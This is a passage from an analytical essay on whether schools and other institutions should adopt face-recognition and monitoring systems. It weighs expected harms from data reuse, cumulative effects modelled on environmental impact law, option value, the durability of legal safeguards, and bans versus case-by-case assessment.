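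Some of the fall in H may be real, since any harm that consisted of parents' discomfort shrinks when they stop feeling it. But a pupil who misses an exam because of a wrong match is harmed as much as before. An assessor could therefore record discomfort and practical harm separately at the start, and lower the practical part only on evidence about the system's errors, leaks and police requests. People who have got used to one scan may also be more willing to accept the next use, which raises Δp. An assessment that included the fall in H but not the rise in Δp would count habituation only as a benefit.

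### Ten schools

Now take ten such schools. Suppose each one that adopts adds one percentage point to the chance that the regional government will link all ten schools' records, and that linking them would cost the average pupil €2,000. Each head teacher puts the expected harm to the school's own pupils at 1 per cent of €2 million, or €20,000. The gain from adopting is €40,000, so the school adopts, and this is the better choice for its own staff and pupils whatever the other nine do.

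But the extra percentage point affects the pupils of all ten schools, so the expected harm from each adoption is 1 per cent of €20 million, or €200,000. S is the €180,000 of this that falls on the other nine schools. If all ten adopt, they gain a total of €400,000 and cause €2 million of expected harm, which leaves each school €160,000 worse off than if none had adopted. With S included, a school should adopt only if its cameras add less than 0.2 percentage points to the chance of linking, a tenth of the limit for a school on its own.

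S also covers imitation. Suppose one school's cameras make it ten percentage points more likely that a school in the next town will buy its own. If that second purchase would do €160,000 more harm than good, the increased chance of it adds €16,000 to S. If the second purchase would do more good than harm, the increased chance reduces S, so the prospect of being copied is no reason to refuse the first system.

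A head teacher can hardly estimate S, because it depends on what other schools have bought and plan to buy. A regional education department or a data protection regulator is better placed to do so. In Paraná, estimating S would have been fairly easy, since one department chose the system for the whole state and one state company stored the photographs.

### How environmental law counts accumulation

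Environmental regulators have faced a similar problem for decades. A road that drains 1 per cent of a marsh looks harmless, but 50 such roads would drain half of it. In the United States, the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the effects of a major project before they approve it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Environmental Reviews and the 118th Congress*, regulations under the act required agencies to consider direct, indirect and cumulative effects.

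A road's direct effect is to drain a marsh, and an indirect effect might be to attract housing. Its cumulative effect is what it adds to the losses from other past, present and reasonably foreseeable projects, whoever builds them. In the school example, the later police use resembles an indirect effect, and the linking of ten schools' records resembles a cumulative one.

The United States has mostly dropped the duty to assess cumulative impacts. According to Harvard Law School's *Federal Environmental Justice Tracker*, the definition of cumulative impacts dates from the original 1978 rule, and the government restored it after changes made in 2020. In February 2025 the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House body responsible for the government-wide regulations, revoked them all. The final version appeared in the Federal Register (2026) on 8 January.

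Columbia Law School's *DOI Announces Major Rescission of NEPA Regulations* (2026) reports that the Department of the Interior followed in February 2026 by rescinding more than 80 per cent of its NEPA regulations, including the requirement to analyse direct, indirect and cumulative impacts. Its policies are now in a handbook. Harvard Law School's *Environmental Justice Tracker* (2026) describes similar changes at several other departments, whose new procedures also bar them from doing new research to complete a review.

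Agencies have to study a project's "reasonably foreseeable" effects because Congress put that phrase into the National Environmental Policy Act in 2023. But in *Seven County*, a 2025 case about a railway that would carry oil, the Supreme Court held that the agency did not have to study the effects of drilling and refining at either end of the line. The Congressional Research Service's *Deference Squared* notes that the act is "purely procedural", so an agency has to study the harm but may approve the project anyway.

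Congress has since gone further with the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which became law on 3 December 2026 (White House, *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law*, 2026). The Institute for Progress' *How the Permitting Deal Works* (2026), a favourable account, says the bill writes public comment into NEPA and streamlines court challenges. Bookbinder's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026) criticised the October version because it let a court send a poor review back to the agency but required the court to leave the project's permit in force meanwhile.

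A separate bill, the SPEED Act, would bar agencies from considering a project's effects in relation to "separate existing or potential future projects", according to a U.S. House committee report. If that clause applied to the ten schools, every head teacher would have to leave S out.

Critics reasonably complain that cumulative assessment causes delay and lawsuits. A study of everything that other people might build can also continue indefinitely. If each of the ten schools paid €5,000 to study the other nine, the region would spend €50,000 on ten versions of the same report. One study for the whole region, updated when a school proposes a new system, would be cheaper and probably better.

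A regional study would also need a boundary, which is harder to set for records than for a marsh because records can be sent anywhere. One workable boundary would include every system that holds data on the same people and every system run by the same supplier, since the supplier could link its systems with a single decision. The study could then list the templates each system holds, the staff who can search them and the purchases already planned.

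### What waiting is worth

A school that is unsure about Δp may not have to decide today. Option value is the value of being able to learn more before making a choice that is hard to undo. The idea comes from Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that could destroy public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain future values with their averages will choose the irreversible option too often, even if they don't mind risk.

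OECD's *Quasi-option value* uses the example of a forest that its owner could turn into farmland. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis compares clearing the forest now with keeping it forever. It leaves out the option of keeping the forest for now and deciding later, when biologists may know whether it contains something valuable. The owner can still clear the forest next year but can't restore it after clearing it.

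The same reasoning applies to the school. Suppose its five-year gain is still €40,000, and it thinks it equally likely that the templates are harmless or that enrolling pupils raises the chance of the €2 million harm by three percentage points, adding €60,000 of expected harm. By waiting a year, the school would lose €8,000 of savings but learn which possibility is true.

| Choice | Result if harmless | Result if risky | Average |
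|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt now, with no way to undo it | €40,000 | −€20,000 | €10,000 |
| Wait a year, then decide | €32,000 | €0 | €16,000 |
| Adopt now, and undo it completely after a year if risky | €40,000 | €8,000 | €24,000 |

Adopting now looks worthwhile because its average value is positive, but waiting is worth €6,000 more. The last row assumes that no harm happens in the first year and that the school can then erase every trace of the system. In that case, the school should start immediately, because doing so is worth €8,000 more on average than waiting. It could therefore spend up to €8,000 on safeguards that make the decision reversible.

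As the OECD points out, there is nothing to gain from delay if more information cannot resolve the uncertainty. Somebody also has to collect that information, and if all ten schools wait for each other, nobody will. A short trial at one school can provide only part of it. Three weeks in Skellefteå could show how many minutes a camera saved, but not whether the police would ask for the pictures eight years later. Long records from places that already have such systems would be more useful for that.

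Collecting face data is also only partly irreversible. The OECD says the same of clearing forests, since a new forest can grow on abandoned farmland, though it will differ from the old one. A school can delete its face templates, but it can't recall a copy that someone else has already used. When Sweden's regulator found that the police had used Clearview AI unlawfully, it could only order them to try to have the data erased.

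Delay can also cause irreversible harm. If a lorry driver falls asleep and fatally crashes this year, an alarm introduced next year will come too late. Option value is therefore a much stronger reason to delay an automated roll call than to delay a safety device that works.

Economists have few ways to measure how much option value matters in practice. The OECD describes a study of forests in Costa Rica in which option value justified some extra conservation but mattered considerably less than getting the ordinary values right. In a survey of 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa, the chance to wait a year and learn more was worth over 75 per cent of what people would pay for cleaner water.

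The theory also has exceptions, mostly in decisions about how much to do rather than whether to do it. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the effect holds more widely than economists had generally recognised. A school's choice to enrol every pupil is close to all or nothing, so the simple version probably applies. Still, the Costa Rican result suggests that an assessor should spend more effort on H and Δp than on refining the value of delay.

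### Which safeguards lower the chance of harm?

A safeguard can turn a bad proposal into a good one by lowering Δp. If the school expects three points of extra risk without the safeguard and one point with it, the expected harm falls from €60,000 to €20,000, and the €40,000 gain now justifies the system. But if the safeguard has an even chance of failing, Δp averages two points and the school only breaks even. In this example, the system is worth adopting only if the safeguard is more likely to work than to fail, and the evidence on that varies a lot between safeguards.

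Storing each face template on its owner's card or phone is probably the strongest protection, because an official who wanted to search the faces would first have to collect the templates. The evidence for this comes mainly from how such systems work, since nobody has followed them for years to see whether institutions later moved the templates to a server. This approach also removes much of the convenience. Pupils in Skellefteå forgot their plastic tags, and they would forget these cards just as often. The main remaining benefit over an ordinary card is that nobody can sign in for a friend.

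Deletion dates work if the institution deletes the data and has not already passed them on. Most of the Brazilian school authorities that described their practice to InternetLab keep face data after pupils leave, and Bocconi kept exam data for longer than it needed. An institution can also change its own deletion date. Regular outside checks would help if they required proof of when the data were deleted, much as ANPD asked Paraná to prove when it had switched off its software.

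**Legal limits on reuse.** A statute is harder to change than an office policy, but governments do change them.

| Limit | Set | Loosened | Years it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden: preventive phone tapping only for foreigners linked to terrorism | 1973 | 2007 | 34 |
| Denmark: no registration of people charged with burglary in the police DNA database | 2000 | 2005 | 5 |
| Sweden: police may not direct the interception of international cables | 2008 | 2013 | 5 |

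These cases became known because the limits failed, so they make such limits look weaker than they are. The Danish limit had also partly failed before parliament changed it, since the police stored traces from burglaries within months. Even so, a limit that lasts five years is valuable if the institution deletes its data quickly. It fully protects a template that the school deletes after one year, but it may not protect one that the school keeps for 14.

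After France's permission to run software on Olympic security footage expired, nearly a year passed before parliament renewed it. The expiry clause had an effect, because the government had to find a suitable bill and defend the software again. But parliament has extended the experiment to 2030 despite weak results. An expiry clause would be stronger if the original law set a standard for renewal, such as the number of useful alerts, and required the authorities to switch off the software and delete the data if the software fell short.

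New York put the expiry date on a ban rather than on an approval. The state temporarily barred schools from using face recognition while officials studied it, which kept schools from coming to depend on the technology.

### Objections to the rule

The numbers are guesses, and a precise-looking sum can hide this. Nobody can say, for example, whether Δp is 1 per cent or 3 per cent. The school can address this by publishing the break-even value of Δp and asking whether the true value is likely to be above or below it. If H is €200,000, the break-even value is 20 per cent, so a governor who thinks Δp is 0.5 per cent and one who thinks it is 5 per cent should both accept the system. If H is €2 million, the break-even value is 2 per cent, so the two governors would reach opposite conclusions and the school would need a better estimate of Δp.

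An institution that wants a camera could still enter a tiny Δp. This serious weakness is a good reason for the regulator or an outside assessor to supply the number. The institution should measure b itself, since it knows its own work and time savings are easy to check. Yet Paraná claimed a saving for years without producing a study done after the cameras were installed.

The rule counts only the extra chance of a later use that adopting a system creates. This answers another objection, that the reasoning could block almost any technology because people can imagine a terrible later use for it. An assessor should have to name the later use, say who would want it and explain what obstacle the system removes. Eugene Volokh's mechanisms help with this, because an assessor can check whether the system makes the next step cheaper. A camera that counts heads and stores no faces removes hardly any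 obstacle to a police search. If its Δp were one in 10,000, the expected harm would be €200, and even a small saving would justify it.

A risk assessment should count unexpected benefits in the same way. If a school counts the chance that the police will misuse a database, it should also count the chance that the database will one day be useful. Counting only the bad outcomes would bias the decision towards refusal.

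Refusing a system also has disadvantages. If the school refuses, it gives up 1,000 hours of saved staff time over five years, which teachers could have spent with pupils. A university that refuses every form of remote monitoring may shut out students who cannot travel. The left side of the rule includes these losses, and for some systems they easily outweigh the right side. An alarm that prevents a fatal crash has a large b, and a small Δp if the camera doesn't store recordings.

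The people who gain are often not the people at risk, and the rule does not address this. In the school example, staff gain the €40,000 and pupils bear the expected harm, so a system could pass the rule and leave every pupil worse off. A school could reduce the problem by spending the hours it saves on the pupils, or by letting families refuse without losing anything. Refusal also lowers H, because pupils who opt out have no template that could be misused.

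### Ban, assess or wait for harm?

People who accept the rule can still disagree about how governments should apply it. Some want to ban certain uses, as New York did with face recognition in schools and the EU did with most software that infers workers' emotions. Others prefer to judge systems case by case, which is the usual approach in European data protection law. Still others think governments should step in only when somebody has shown harm.

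The case for a ban depends on how often assessors approve harmful proposals. Suppose 100 schools propose face-scan registers. Ten of the proposals would each do €20,000 of net good, and the other 90 would each do €50,000 of net harm. An assessor who approves nine of the good ones gains €180,000, but approving four bad ones would lose €200,000. The assessor therefore has to reject about 96 per cent of the bad proposals to do more good than harm, before counting the cost of the assessments. If the assessor is less reliable than that, a ban does better.

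If half of the proposals were good, however, the assessor could wrongly approve about a third of the bad ones and still do better than a ban. The argument for a ban therefore depends mainly on how often such systems are worth having. For face-scan registers, the measured savings are so small that good proposals are probably rare.

Judging systems case by case lets useful ones go ahead. It also lets regulators and courts keep the useful part of a system and reject the rest, as France's highest administrative court did with Amazon's scanners. But it depends on someone making the judgement early and independently. Paraná's assessment dealt mainly with data leaks, and the regulator did not suspend the scans until five years after the pilot.

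People who would wait for evidence of harm can point out that many warnings about creep have been speculative. Governments that forbid a technology also learn little about what it would have done. Waiting works well when people notice the harm quickly and the institution can reverse it, as with Microsoft's Productivity Score. It works badly when a pupil never finds out why an official stopped her, or when the harm comes ten years after the school collected the data. People who favour waiting should at least want institutions to publish their errors, leaks and police requests for data, because otherwise few people could show harm.

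The right approach for a system depends mostly on whether people would notice the harm and whether anyone could undo it. For most office software that counts tasks, regulators can wait for complaints. Cameras that look for crowds or abandoned bags without identifying anyone are better judged case by case, with an expiry date on any approval. Harm from a searchable database of children's faces would be hard to notice and hard to undo, and the database would save only a few minutes a day, so a ban is the better starting point. A government that thought it had a real need could still ask parliament for an exception, but it would have to defend its estimate of the time saved before photographing any pupils.
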